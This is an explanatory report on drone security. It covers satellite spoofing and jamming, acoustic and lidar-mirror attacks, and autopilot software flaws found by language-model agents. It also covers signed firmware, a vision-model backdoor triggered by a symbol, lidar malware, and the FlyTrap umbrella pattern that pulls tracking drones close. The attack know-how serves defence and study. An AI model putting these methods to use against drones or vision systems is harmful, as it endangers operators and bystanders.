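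The independent source has errors too, and they set a limit on what it can catch. Suppose it drifts by up to γ centimetres a second during a flight of T seconds. To avoid false alarms, the detector has to tolerate a disagreement of γT. In the worst case the drift runs in the same direction as an attack that starts at time s, and hides another γT of it. The attack's speed v therefore triggers an alarm only if:

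v × (T − s) − γT > γT, or v > 2γ / (1 − s/T)

For attacks that began a quarter of the way through the flight, this formula gives a limit of 2.67γ. Park and Yoo measured 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres a second for sensor noise. If the reference drifts 1 centimetre a second, an attacker could stay just under 4 centimetres a second and move the drone about 2.4 metres in a minute. That distance could matter beside a power line, though it matters little on an open route. Detectors that track changes over time do better, unless the attack and the drift start at the same time.

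Drones in a group can also check their positions by measuring the distances between them. This exposes an attack on one drone but not an attack that shifts them all equally, because the distances stay the same. One such detector caught only 1 of 60 simulated attacks, fewer than its 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce by chance. Park and Yoo point out that a single transmitter can exactly preserve the formation of at most nine receivers, so shifting a large group takes several transmitters.

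GNSS spoofing that preserves a drone group's apparent formation still leaves traces in the raw measurements, because signals from a nearby transmitter reach each drone along a different path. In simulations for *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), these traces were about 123 times stronger in a group 300 metres across than in one 90 metres across, and they weakened with the square of the transmitter's distance. Spoofing may therefore be easier to detect in a delivery fleet spread over a city than in a tight formation, provided that one transmitter reaches several of the fleet's drones and they share their raw data.

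### Spoofing and interference in practice

Jamming is the easier attack. Satellite signals are so weak at ground level that even a modest transmitter can drown them out over a wide area, and Sharifi and colleagues report that cheap jammers are readily available online. A drone that loses its position fixes usually responds as it would to a lost command link, but flying home may fail because it depends on those fixes.

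Jamming often affects drones that are not its target. A delivery company, for example, could lose its position fixes because the police are trying to stop someone else's drone. In July 2026 the UK's Civil Aviation Authority issued guidance after a "dramatic increase" in jamming by the military and police, according to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026). Jamming increased mainly because there were more drones and an urgent need to counter their misuse.

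The best counts of GPS interference come from crewed aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, and a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. Interference can have serious consequences even with a pilot on board. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS.

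There is less evidence of deliberate spoofing against commercial drones. Sharifi and colleagues cite media and agency reports from 2015 and 2016 that spoofing had interfered with US border-patrol drones, which are government aircraft. Park and Yoo cite field demonstrations in which researchers took control of a flying vehicle by spoofing its GPS. Crude spoofing causes sudden jumps or loss of the satellites, which receivers detect fairly easily. Stealthy spoofing imitates the genuine signals and then slowly shifts the false ones. It is harder because the attacker has to know the drone's true position. Jung and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of their own attack, which assumes radar or visual tracking. Remote ID broadcasts may make tracking easier, at least until the drone accepts the false signal.

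An attacker who only wants to stop deliveries does not need such precision. A crude false signal can still leave the drone without a usable position if the flight controller rejects it for long enough.

### Sound and motion sensors

The accelerometers and gyroscopes in a small drone contain tiny moving parts. Sound at the right pitch makes these parts resonate, so the sensor reports movement that did not happen. Sharifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Trippel and colleagues altered sensor readings with ordinary audio equipment. The effect is established in the laboratory, but it is less clear how much it threatens a modern drone in flight.

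*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. According to the review, a false inertial reading affects navigation only if the inertial sensors dominate the combined estimate, and leads to a collision only in some situations. Good satellite fixes or visual tracking would limit the damage. Stabilisation is probably more exposed, because a drone relies heavily on its gyroscopes to stay level and satellite fixes cannot replace them.

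Distance also protects a drone in flight. Sound in open air weakens with distance as a radio signal does, so a loudspeaker 50 metres away delivers 2,500 times less sound energy than one 1 metre away. The risk is greater at a docking station or while a drone hovers low to deliver a parcel. Attacks are also hard to detect because vibration and temperature changes in normal flight can hide them or cause false alarms. A combined attack would be more worrying, because a false satellite position could match the false motion and the two sensors would appear to give consistent readings.

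### Attacks on laser mapping

Two experiments from 2026 show that lidar mapping can fail in places where engineers considered it reliable, though neither used a drone. Both tested the same three SLAM programs: KISS-ICP, which uses only lidar, and FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, which also use inertial sensors.

The first attack, from *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), uses a laser beside the route to send false reflections into the lidar. Earlier attacks added a false wall at a fixed distance, which the software largely ignored when it had plenty of real surfaces to match. D-SLAMSpoof moves the false wall slowly enough that the software does not discard it as an error. The software then treats some of the wall's movement as the vehicle's own.

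The team counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. In simulated attacks on recorded drives, D-SLAMSpoof succeeded 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for the older method. In a real indoor trial with a sensor rig resembling a mobile robot, the success rate was close to 100 percent for all three programs. However, the team processed each recording from this trial 100 times with different random starting values. The result therefore shows that the software failed consistently on those recordings, but not that 100 separate physical attacks would succeed.

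D-SLAMSpoof also requires the attacker to know the lidar's scan pattern. The trial used an older sensor. Newer sensors that vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a signature can reject false reflections.

The second attack, described in *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), uses a mirror to avoid these protections. The lidar's own pulses bounce off the mirror to real objects and back, so those objects appear in the wrong place. A signature check accepts the pulses because they are genuine. Turning the mirror moves these ghost objects and misleads the matching software.

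Researchers drove an electric wheelchair carrying a modern lidar with signature checks along an outdoor course. A shop-bought, full-length mirror caused position errors of 6.03 metres in KISS-ICP, 3.46 metres in FAST-LIO2 and 4.77 metres in GLIM. The errors were smaller in FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, which also use inertial sensors, but still large enough to cause a collision. In simulation, the errors averaged 2.29 to 3.31 metres, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 metres for a randomly placed mirror and 0.06 to 0.21 metres with no mirror.

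MirrorDrift's advantage over a randomly placed mirror largely disappeared when the mirror was more than about 3 metres from the route. Wind prevented the team from using its motorised mount outdoors, so someone turned the mirror by hand.

The matching principle also applies to drones, but the success rates do not carry over, because a delivery drone at cruising height will rarely pass within 3 metres of a mirror and an attacker's laser would have to follow it in three dimensions. Take-off, landing and close inspection work bring a drone much nearer to surfaces that an attacker could use. Height may also increase the risk in one respect, because fewer surfaces are in view and the software has less real data to check a false wall against.

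The tested programs did not use satellite positioning, so neither attack had to overcome it. A drone outdoors could compare its laser-based position with a satellite fix and detect an error of several metres. The results therefore matter most for flights under bridges, inside buildings or in places where someone has already jammed satellite signals. The mirror problem may also affect an inspection drone beside a glass tower without an attacker, since reflective surfaces are known to cause mapping errors.

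### What each defence relies on

To counter spoofing, Europe's Galileo system has offered message authentication since 2025, which lets a receiver confirm that the navigation message came from Galileo. The service does not protect the signal's travel time, which the receiver uses to measure its distance from the satellite. An attacker could record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it a microsecond late, which would add about 300 metres to the measured distance while the message still passed the check.

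Galileo's new Signal Authentication Service encrypts part of the signal that receivers use for timing. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated positions from five satellites transmitting the encrypted signal. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) describes this as the first civil position with both the message and the distances authenticated. Validation will take place in 2027, before the service becomes operational. Drone operators can already use message authentication if their receivers support it, but they have to wait for the stronger protection of authenticated distances.

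Neither service can authenticate a signal that the receiver cannot pick up. A Finnish study found that strong jamming can degrade Galileo's message authentication, according to RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026).

Using several satellite systems makes a receiver harder to attack because there are more signals to jam or imitate, although a strong enough jammer can block them all. A receiver that combines authenticated Galileo signals with unauthenticated ones also needs a way to decide which to trust when they disagree. Averaging them loses part of the protection that authentication provides.

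The inertial check in the D-SLAMSpoof study works against sudden errors by comparing the motion from the lidar with the motion from other onboard sensors, and switching to those sensors when the two disagree. In simulation, 96 percent of its alarms were correct and it caught 97 percent of the attacks' effects. But the study's inertial sensing includes wheel rotation, which gives ground vehicles a steady measure of speed. A drone has no wheels, so its position estimate would probably drift sooner after the switch. D-SLAMSpoof also reports that the detector's settings were hard to choose for an unknown route.

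Visual navigation can work for longer than inertial sensing, but it needs light and recognisable features. In Park and Yoo's simulation, a camera looking at known landmarks tracked a drone to within 4 to 7 centimetres inside an area of about 4 metres, but the error grew sharply beyond that. Zhang and colleagues describe how attackers can also use projected light to give a drone's downward camera false fixed points to follow, especially indoors or at low height. This causes drift even if the drone recognises every object correctly.

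| Defence | What the drone has to trust | How that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite authentication | Galileo's keys and the receiver's checks | Jamming; delayed signals until encrypted timing is in service |
| Several satellite systems | The receiver's choice between conflicting signals | Jamming or spoofing of all the systems |
| Inertial cross-check | Accelerometers and gyroscopes | Drift, slow offsets, sound |
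| Laser mapping | Reflections from nearby surfaces | False pulses, mirrors, too few surfaces |
| Visual navigation | Cameras, lighting and landmark data | Darkness, plain surfaces, projected light |

Because every defence relies on another sensor, an operator gains most by combining sensors that are hard for one attacker to corrupt together. A satellite receiver and a downward camera make a better pair than two satellite receivers. When two sensors disagree, it is not always clear which is wrong, so a drone that has to continue its flight needs a third.

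Park and Yoo simulated a recovery method that uses independent position references on some drones to correct the whole group. The method depended heavily on most of these references being correct, with an error of 0.31 metres when a quarter were false and 2.27 metres when half were false. A 10 percent rate of simultaneous failure among the references cut the detection rate from 100 percent to 17 percent. A fleet in which every drone uses the same landmark map is vulnerable to this kind of common-mode failure.

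## Flight software, firmware and suppliers

A drone can receive a genuine command, have an accurate position and still do the wrong thing because its software contains a mistake or because someone changed the software before it reached the aircraft. The flight controller, radio, cameras and any laser sensor all run firmware, the software built into a device, and the fleet operator usually writes none of it.

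### Memory errors, unsafe settings and logic flaws

A memory error can occur when a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. NVD's *CVE-2026-32743 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes one in the PX4 autopilot. PX4 reserved 60 bytes for the location of a log file but did not check that the location would fit before copying it. An attacker with access to the drone's MAVLink connection could supply a location that was too long and crash the part of the software that handles MAVLink, cutting off both commands and status reports. PX4's developers have fixed this error and a similar one in the code that reads data from a radio receiver, which OSV's *CVE-2026-32706* (2026) rates 7.1 out of 10 for severity.

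Automated scanners are good at finding memory errors because these errors follow recognisable patterns. Monthly scans of ArduPilot found 889 defects over four years, most of them involving memory or corrupted data, according to Konapalli and colleagues. When the scans stopped in 2019, 431 defects were still unresolved.

Settings can be unsafe even when the code is sound. ArduPilot and PX4 have a large number of adjustable values, and two values that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Suppose two settings, a and b, determine how strongly a drone corrects its tilt. In a simplified model:

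new tilt error = (1 − a × b) × old tilt error

If setting a is 1.5 and setting b is 1, each correction multiplies the error by −0.5, so the drone overshoots but the error halves each time. If both are 1.5, each correction multiplies the error by −1.25, so the drone swings further each time, and an error of 10 degrees grows to more than 30 after five corrections. A check that allows each setting to be anything up to 1.5 would accept both combinations. An attacker who can change the settings could therefore destabilise the drone using only values that the check allows.

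*RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to repair risky combinations of settings during flight. The system watched simulated ArduPilot flights for straying, loss of thrust, stalled progress and crashes, then asked a language model for better settings, up to five times per flight. Across 1,421 risky combinations, the success rate was 97 percent with the DeepSeek model and 82 percent with Qwen. DeepSeek's rate understates how well its repairs worked, because most of the remaining flights never triggered one. It succeeded every time the system asked it for help, in 1.17 attempts on average. However, the system acts only after the drone has started to fly badly, which may be too late beside a building. It also needs permission to change settings in flight, which an attacker could misuse.

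A logic flaw makes an aircraft do the wrong thing even though every line of code runs correctly. Two PX4 flaws listed on releasealert.dev's *npuwyw/PX4-Autopilot* are of this type. One involves a rule that lets the motors restart in mid-air without pre-flight checks, because a falling drone has no time for them. PX4 also applies this rule to a drone that has just landed. If the pilot switches to manual control and restarts the motors within five seconds, the software skips the checks, and a raised throttle stick sends the drone straight up.

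Logic flaws appear to be by far the most common kind of software flaw. *PGPATCH* (2022) examined 1,257 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4 from 2014 to 2021 and classified 98.2 percent as logic bugs, which change the vehicle's physical behaviour without stopping the program. This definition is broad and includes some faults in settings. Logic bugs are also hard to trace. Konapalli and colleagues cite a study of 569 autopilot bugs, which found that developers had to rely on flight logs, settings, and trial and error.

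### How Impossible Mission Finder works

A crash is easy for a testing program to recognise, but a drone flying smoothly to the wrong place is not. Earlier tools relied on people to write rules for correct behaviour, and could find only violations of those rules. *PGFuzz* (2021) used 56 such rules to find 156 previously unknown bugs in three autopilots, and developers have acknowledged 106 of them.

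*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with language models. PX4 and ArduPilot each contain more than six million lines of code, far too much for the models to consider at once, so the paper's system, Impossible Mission Finder, first extracts a "slice" for each MAVLink command. The models read this slice, which contains the code that the command can affect, from where the message arrives to the modules that act on it.

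Slices are especially useful for PX4, whose modules exchange data through named topics and never call each other directly. Someone reading a single file therefore cannot see where the data goes next. The slicing software matches the topic names to connect the module that posts the data with the modules that read it.

Three language-model agents then do the work:

1. The auditor reads the slices, opens other files if it needs them, and proposes a specific way in which the drone might misbehave.
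2. The tester turns that proposal into a simulated flight, using the same kinds of command that a ground station can send. In a sample of 50 proposals, it produced a valid test at the first attempt for 36 and within three attempts for 46.
3. The log analyser reads the record of the simulated flight and decides whether the predicted misbehaviour happened.

The auditor and tester used GPT-5.4, and the log analyser used the smaller GPT-OSS-120B. Liang and colleagues tested the log analyser separately on 25 faulty flights and 25 normal ones. It caught 19 of the faulty flights and wrongly flagged 3 normal ones. Without the auditor's prediction, it caught 18 but wrongly flagged 11, so the prediction mainly reduced false alarms. An older detector that used only the drone's motion caught 4 and wrongly flagged 15.

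### A home altitude changed in flight

The study's main example concerns the home position, the point to which a drone returns. A mission can give the height of a waypoint relative to home, in which case PX4 calculates:

target altitude = home altitude + waypoint height

Suppose home is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home. PX4 sets a target of 150 metres and the drone flies towards it. On the way, the operator changes the home altitude to 110 metres. The following then happens:

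1. The steering software keeps the old target of 150 metres, because PX4 updates it only when the drone reaches a waypoint or the mission changes.
2. The arrival check, which runs continuously, uses the new home altitude and now requires the drone to be at about 160 metres.
3. The drone arrives at 150 metres. If the check allows an error of 2 metres, the drone is still 8 metres outside the limit.
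4. PX4 does not register the arrival, so it does not update the steering target, and the drone never climbs to the height that would satisfy the check.

The drone loiters near the waypoint and never starts the rest of the mission. Each calculation is correct for the home altitude it uses, and nothing crashes, so an ordinary scanner detects nothing.

Liang and colleagues used this flaw to compare GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS and Llama 4 Scout. Each model had three attempts with a slice of the code prepared by hand and three with the full source files for navigation and missions. GPT-5.4 found the flaw every time from the slice, and the smaller models sometimes noticed part of it. No model found it in the full files, where they reported simpler problems such as numbers too large for their storage space.

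The comparison is small, and the people who prepared the slice already knew where the flaw was. GPT-5.4 could recognise the flaw when given the right code, but selecting that code is much of the work of finding a flaw. Stronger models have since appeared and may need less help.

A broader test supports the use of slices, at least for PX4. The team gave the auditor five groups of commands that had caused problems before. With automatically prepared slices, it proposed 28 flaws in PX4, compared with 17 when it could only search the files. For ArduPilot, where modules call each other directly, it proposed 23 with slices and 22 without. The proposed flaws were not confirmed, so the test does not show how many more real flaws the slices would reveal.

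### The 105 flaws

The full search began with 428 proposals and ended with 105 previously unknown flaws.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the auditor | 428 |
| Testable without special hardware | 193 |
| Reported by the log analyser | 147 |
| Confirmed by two human experts | 107 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 105 |

The total is probably too low. The simulator could not test 235 proposals that involved hardware such as cameras and winches, and many delivery drones use a winch to lower parcels. The log analyser also missed 6 of 25 faulty flights in its own test, so some of the 46 proposals it rejected may describe real flaws. But the experts rejected 40 of its 147 reports, about 27 percent, so developers would need to check its output before relying on it.

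| Kind of flaw | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled command values | 57 | ArduPilot accepts a negative waiting time and skips the wait |
| Inconsistent internal state | 29 | PX4 switches to "Hold" after a pause command but flies on to the next waypoint |
| Departure from the MAVLink specification | 11 | PX4 treats a setting for leaving a holding pattern as a direction to face |
| Safeguard not enforced | 8 | A command sends the drone towards restricted airspace without a geofence check |

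The pause flaw is particularly dangerous because the operator's screen shows the expected mode. An operator who paused a drone to avoid a crane would get no warning from the display that the drone was still approaching it.

Several of the flaws affect no-fly zones. PX4 checks a mission against the zones when the operator uploads it, but it does not reliably check again if the operator later adds a zone across the route. It can also accept a new home position inside a no-fly zone and then fly there when told to return. In a narrow corridor between two zones, PX4 can steer the drone out of one zone and into the other, and the drone may go back and forth until someone takes over.

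Another flaw could cause a drone to put down its payload in the wrong place. ArduPilot accepts latitude zero, longitude zero as a valid delivery location, but later treats those coordinates as "no location given" and starts putting the payload down wherever the drone is. Zeros often stand in for missing data, so a fault in an ordering system could plausibly trigger this without an attacker.

### Which flaws an outsider could trigger

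Liang and colleagues do not count how many of the 105 flaws an outsider could trigger. Their tests used commands that a ground station can send, so the number depends mainly on who else can send them. If the operator leaves MAVLink unauthenticated, a weakness catalogued as CVE-2026-1579, anyone who reaches the link could probably trigger most of the flaws. But that attacker could also order the drone to land, so they would gain little from a subtle flaw except a way to make sabotage look like a malfunction.

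Message signing blocks these direct attacks, so an outsider has to wait for the operator to create the right conditions. For example, if an operator has moved the home position into a no-fly zone, a jammer could cut the command link and cause the drone to return there. An outsider can probably exploit only a minority of the 105 flaws this way, because more than half involve mishandled command values, which a jammer cannot supply.

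The flaws may be more useful to an intruder with limited access. Someone who can edit missions on a fleet platform but cannot fly the drones directly could use a badly handled mission value to get around that limit.

### What automated discovery changes

PX4 and ArduPilot are open source, so attackers can search the same code as defenders. Liang and colleagues have also published their list of flaws and their software. An attacker needs only one flaw that works against a particular fleet, while developers have to confirm each report, write a fix and make sure it causes no new problems. ArduPilot's 431 unresolved defects suggest that finding faults was not the main bottleneck even before language models.

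Defenders have some advantages. They can search new code before releasing it, and each confirmed flaw comes with a simulated flight that they can rerun after every later code change. They can also test their private modifications, which an outsider may not have, and an attacker who finds a flaw still needs a way to reach the drone.

A fleet operator is likely to be most at risk between the release of a patch and its installation. Attackers can see from the patch exactly what was wrong with the old version, and language models make it easier to work out how to exploit the flaw. An operator that takes six months to install updates will therefore be at greater risk than before, even if the software contains fewer flaws.

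### The DJI study of 2023

Closed firmware is harder to study but can still be vulnerable. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) tested drones from DJI, the largest manufacturer, without access to the source code. They used fuzzing, which means sending a program many partly random inputs and watching for failures. A full run tested about 7.8 million commands in roughly nine hours.

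The researchers also monitored DJI's phone app for unexpected changes, which let them find flaws that caused no crash. One command changed a drone's supposedly permanent serial number. Another changed the name of its Wi-Fi network, and the researchers then found that an attacker could use the same flaw to run commands on the drone.

The team found 16 vulnerabilities, including memory errors in the flight controller and a debugging feature that accepted any response to its security challenge. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the operator's phone and controller, and some could crash a drone in flight. But the attacker first had to control the phone or the controller, so radio access alone was not enough. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023) adds that attackers could override the software that keeps drones away from airports and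 prisons.

The same study decoded DroneID, DJI's identification broadcast, which predates the Remote ID rules. The signal was not encrypted, although DJI had said it was. A single message gave the locations of both the drone and its pilot. The experimental receiver had a range of only about 10 metres, but the team had not tried to optimise it.

DJI fixed all the reported bugs. According to DJI's *Get The Facts*, the identification signal was unencrypted by design until the company switched to an encrypted protocol in 2023. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Reverse Engineering the Security Risks of the AeroScope Drone Detection Module* notes that older aircraft and those without the update still broadcast unencrypted messages. Encryption gives pilots less privacy than it might seem to, because Remote ID now requires an open broadcast.

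More recent work suggests that such flaws are still common. Help Net Security's *The fight to lock down drones and their supply chains* reports that Nozomi Networks Labs found nine vulnerabilities in a commercial drone's Wi-Fi transfer mode, some of which could expose photographs and video.

### How an update reaches the aircraft

To update the hypothetical delivery fleet, developers combine their own code with components from other projects. A build server turns the result into a firmware image, and the manufacturer signs it. The fleet platform downloads the image and sends it to the docking stations, which pass it to the drones. Each drone checks the signature, installs the image and restarts.

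The signature protects the firmware image after it leaves the manufacturer. The manufacturer computes a short digital fingerprint of the image and signs it with a private key. The drone checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create new signatures. A thief who takes a drone apart therefore finds nothing that would help forge an update, whereas one who steals the shared key used for MAVLink messages could forge those messages. An intruder in a docking station could block or delay an update but could not alter it unnoticed.

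Firmware signing works only if the signature covers everything the device loads. DJI signed its firmware, but Schiller and colleagues found that one radio chip checked the signature and then loaded unsigned files that could change the firmware in memory. With physical access, they used such files to run their own code while the signature remained valid. Unsigned calibration tables and settings can create a similar gap.

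Checking firmware only at installation does not help if someone later rewrites the drone's storage directly. Secure boot repeats the check every time the drone is switched on. A small program in read-only memory verifies the next program, which verifies the firmware before running it. If someone steals a drone, alters its firmware and returns it, the drone should fail to start.

Old firmware is also a risk because its signature is still valid. An attacker could reinstall a version of PX4 that contains the 60-byte memory error and then exploit it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase. If the counter is at 17, the drone rejects any image numbered 16 or lower. The operator also cannot go back to the old version if the new one flies badly, so it is sensible to try an update on a few aircraft before raising the counter on the rest.

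A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records the name and version of every piece of software in a product. It should also cover the firmware in radios and sensors, which the main update may not change. When someone discovers a flaw in PX4, the operator can use the list to see immediately which aircraft contain the affected version, including those whose makers sell PX4 under another name. The list does not block attacks itself.

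| Problem | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters an update on its way to the drone | Signing | Files that the signature does not cover |
| Someone rewrites the firmware on a parked or stolen drone | Secure start-up | Parts that do not have it |
| Someone reinstalls an old, flawed version | Rollback protection | Flaws in the current version |
| A shared component turns out to be flawed | Component list | Writing and installing the repair |
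| Someone adds malicious code before signing | Code review and a protected build server | Code that reviewers miss |

The last and hardest problem is malicious code that the manufacturer has signed. Hallyburton and Pajic point out in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) that a valid signature proves that a software image is authentic but not that it is harmless. If an intruder changes the code on the build server, the manufacturer signs the malicious image and every drone in the fleet accepts it.

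Some drones still lack even basic firmware protections. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) describes verified start-up and signed updates as recent proposals for making drones more secure, and firmware authenticity as an open problem in civilian use. A fleet operator should therefore ask a manufacturer which parts of the aircraft each protection covers.

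### Tampered model files

The vision model on a companion computer is also software from a supplier, but nobody can review it like ordinary code. It consists of numbers, often millions of them, set during training, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them how the model will behave.

Someone who controls an image-recognition model's training can add a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular mark or object appears in the image. For example, it might detect power lines in ordinary images but miss them when a certain symbol is nearby. If none of the operator's 10,000 test images contains that symbol, the tampered model can score as well as a clean one.

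Signing the model file stops someone from replacing it after the supplier has approved it, but does not help if the approved model already contained a backdoor. A useful component list would therefore record who trained the model, what data they used and which earlier model they started from. An operator can also compare the model with one from an unrelated supplier, because the same hidden trigger is unlikely to affect both.

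Some model formats can also contain program code that runs when the companion computer opens the file, so a malicious file could take over the computer before the model analyses any images. Formats that store only numbers avoid this risk.

### Malware inside a laser sensor

Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrated an attack one step earlier, inside the sensor that supplies the data. They put malware into the firmware of a lidar, where it stayed dormant until the sensor picked up a coded light signal. It could then add false objects to the sensor's output, remove real ones or shut the output off. Replacing the vision model would not have helped, because the data was already false when it reached the model.

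The signal worked from as far as 300 feet (about 90 metres) and on a vehicle passing at 35 miles an hour. It only had to activate the malware, so the attacker did not need to keep aiming at the sensor, unlike in the laser attack on mapping software. The researchers then tested three effects on an autonomous ground vehicle running its normal production software. Shutting off the lidar caused an emergency stop, and adding false people to the lidar data in the vehicle's path made it abandon its mission. When the malware hid a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into it. The vehicle also had cameras, but they did not prevent any of these outcomes, probably because its software relied mainly on the lidar to detect nearby obstacles.

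The experiment shows what malware in a sensor could do, but not that an attacker could easily install it. The lidar's manufacturer, Ouster, provided the sensors, and its engineers helped modify the firmware in a closed test environment. The malware also activated by accident several times outdoors, which might have led to its detection in real use. The team did not test a drone. Losing lidar might be a bigger problem for a drone than for the ground vehicle, because a drone cannot stop and wait without using up its battery.

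Sensors are a weak point because protections on the main computer often do not extend to them. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend secure start-up and signed firmware within the sensor, and a check called attestation. In a typical design, the main computer sends the sensor a random number, and the sensor returns a signed answer calculated from that number and the code it is running. An answer that does not match the approved code shows that the sensor's code has changed, and the random number prevents the sensor from replaying an old answer.

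Attestation would detect firmware that someone altered during maintenance, but it would accept malware that was already in the approved version. Only checks on the supplier, such as an independent audit of the firmware before approval, can address that case. Buying sensors from two manufacturers limits how many aircraft one compromised supplier can affect, though the operator has two sets of firmware to audit and update. Restrictions on foreign-made drones may exclude some suppliers that a government distrusts, but an intruder can still break into a trusted supplier's build server.

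## Camera-based recognition, tracking and obstacle avoidance

An attacker can change the output of a drone's vision model without tampering with its software. A printed object in front of the camera may be enough, because the model processes whatever image the camera captures.

### Why a printed pattern can fool a vision model

A vision model turns the colour and brightness of each pixel into scores, such as how likely it is that part of an image shows a person. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the scores are right for the training images, but does little to control the scores for images unlike those. An attacker can therefore search those unfamiliar images for one that gives the score they want.

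In a very simplified model, each pixel x raises or lowers the score according to its weight w:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a model reports a person whenever its score is above 0, and a picture of someone in a plain jacket scores 5. If a pattern on the jacket covers 2,500 pixels and each pixel lowers the score by 0.004, the score falls to −5 and the model no longer reports a person. Real models are more complicated, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can still calculate how each pixel affects the score and improve the pattern in many small steps.

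An adversarial pattern is a visible object or marking that causes a vision model to make mistakes. In a white-box attack, the attacker designs the pattern using knowledge of the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and often designs the pattern on a similar model, hoping that it also works on the target. Designers usually test each version under random tilts, blur and lighting so that the pattern still works when printed and used outdoors.

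A pattern that fools a model in one photograph may have no effect on a flight. The drone takes many pictures a second, and its software may ignore an error that appears in only a few of them. The drone also moves in response to the model's output, which changes the next picture. Turning away takes the pattern out of view and ends the attack, while flying closer makes the pattern larger and clearer, which may strengthen the attack.

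### How FlyTrap pulls a drone closer

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes an attack of the second kind on drones that automatically follow a person. A pattern printed on an umbrella makes the drone fly towards whoever is holding the umbrella. Some US police departments already use drones that track people, and many consumer drones have the same function for filming.

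A typical tracking drone works as follows:

1. The operator selects a person, and the software stores a picture of them and the size of the box around them.
2. In each new frame, a neural network finds the best match for that picture and draws a new box.
3. The drone turns, shifts sideways or changes height to keep the box in the centre.
4. It flies forward if the box is smaller than the original and backward if it is larger.

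The drone therefore judges distance only by the size of the box. In a simple camera, a person of height H at distance d has an apparent height of:

apparent height = f × H / d

Here f is the camera's focal length. If the drone is supposed to stay at distance D, it moves until the box has a height of f × H / D. Now suppose the pattern makes the tracker report only a fraction s of the person's true apparent height. The drone stops moving when:

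s × f × H / d = f × H / D, which gives d = s × D

With s = 0.5 and an intended distance of 10 metres, the drone settles at 5 metres. At 10 metres, the person looks half as tall as expected, as if they were 20 metres away, so the drone flies forward. At 7.5 metres, they seem to be 15 metres away. At 5 metres, the box is back to its original size and the drone stops. If the person then closed the umbrella, the box would be twice the expected height and the drone would back away.

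An umbrella is easy to carry, has a large surface to print on and hides the person behind it. The tracker then draws its box around a small part of the pattern. If the box is half a metre high and the person is 1.7 metres tall, s is 0.29 and the drone settles at 2.9 metres.

These fractions refer to the box's height. Xie and colleagues score their video tests by area, and say that halving the box's area would halve the distance. But if the box keeps its shape, halving its area reduces its height to 71 percent, so a drone meant to stay 10 metres away would stop at about 7.1 metres.

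A fixed value of s cannot easily bring the drone within reach, because to pull it from 10 metres to half a metre, the tracker would have to report one twentieth of the true height. The team's solution, progressive distance-pulling, is a pattern with smaller shapes nested inside larger ones. As the drone approaches and finer detail becomes visible, the tracker locks on to a smaller shape and s falls again.

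### The white-box trials

Xie and colleagues first tested their patterns on recorded video, using four tracking models. They scored each attack by its success rate, the share of trials that produced the outcome the attacker wanted, averaged over many levels of strictness. The progressive patterns scored 53.6 percent on average, compared with 33.9 percent for the simpler patterns and 36.0 percent for a printed photograph of the person. When both the person and the place were unfamiliar, the score fell to 34.0 percent for the progressive patterns and 12.6 percent for the photograph.

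The team then built a tracking drone and tested printed umbrellas against it from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Both progressive umbrellas brought the drone to within half a metre every time, while the simpler umbrellas never did.

For safety, however, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella, instead of flying it, until the box regained its original size. The trials therefore tested the camera and the tracker in a closed loop, but not the effects of wind, momentum or a sudden loss of tracking. They also used the same person and place as the training videos. The paper reports 100 percent success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this result is less informative because some trials started closer than that.

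### Three commercial drones

The team also flew three consumer drones without knowing how their tracking software worked, making ten flights with each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m or crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

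By the distance formula, the Mini 4 Pro's tracker must have reported half the true height or less in the three flights that ended within 6 metres. In one recorded flight, the drone descended at 2.5 metres a second while flying forward at 5 metres a second. The team also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after the umbrella drew it close.

The two lighter drones rushed towards the umbrella and often hit it. Xie and colleagues suspect that these drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has. Another likely reason is that they had no other system on board to correct the tracker's errors. DroneXL (2026) reports that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors.

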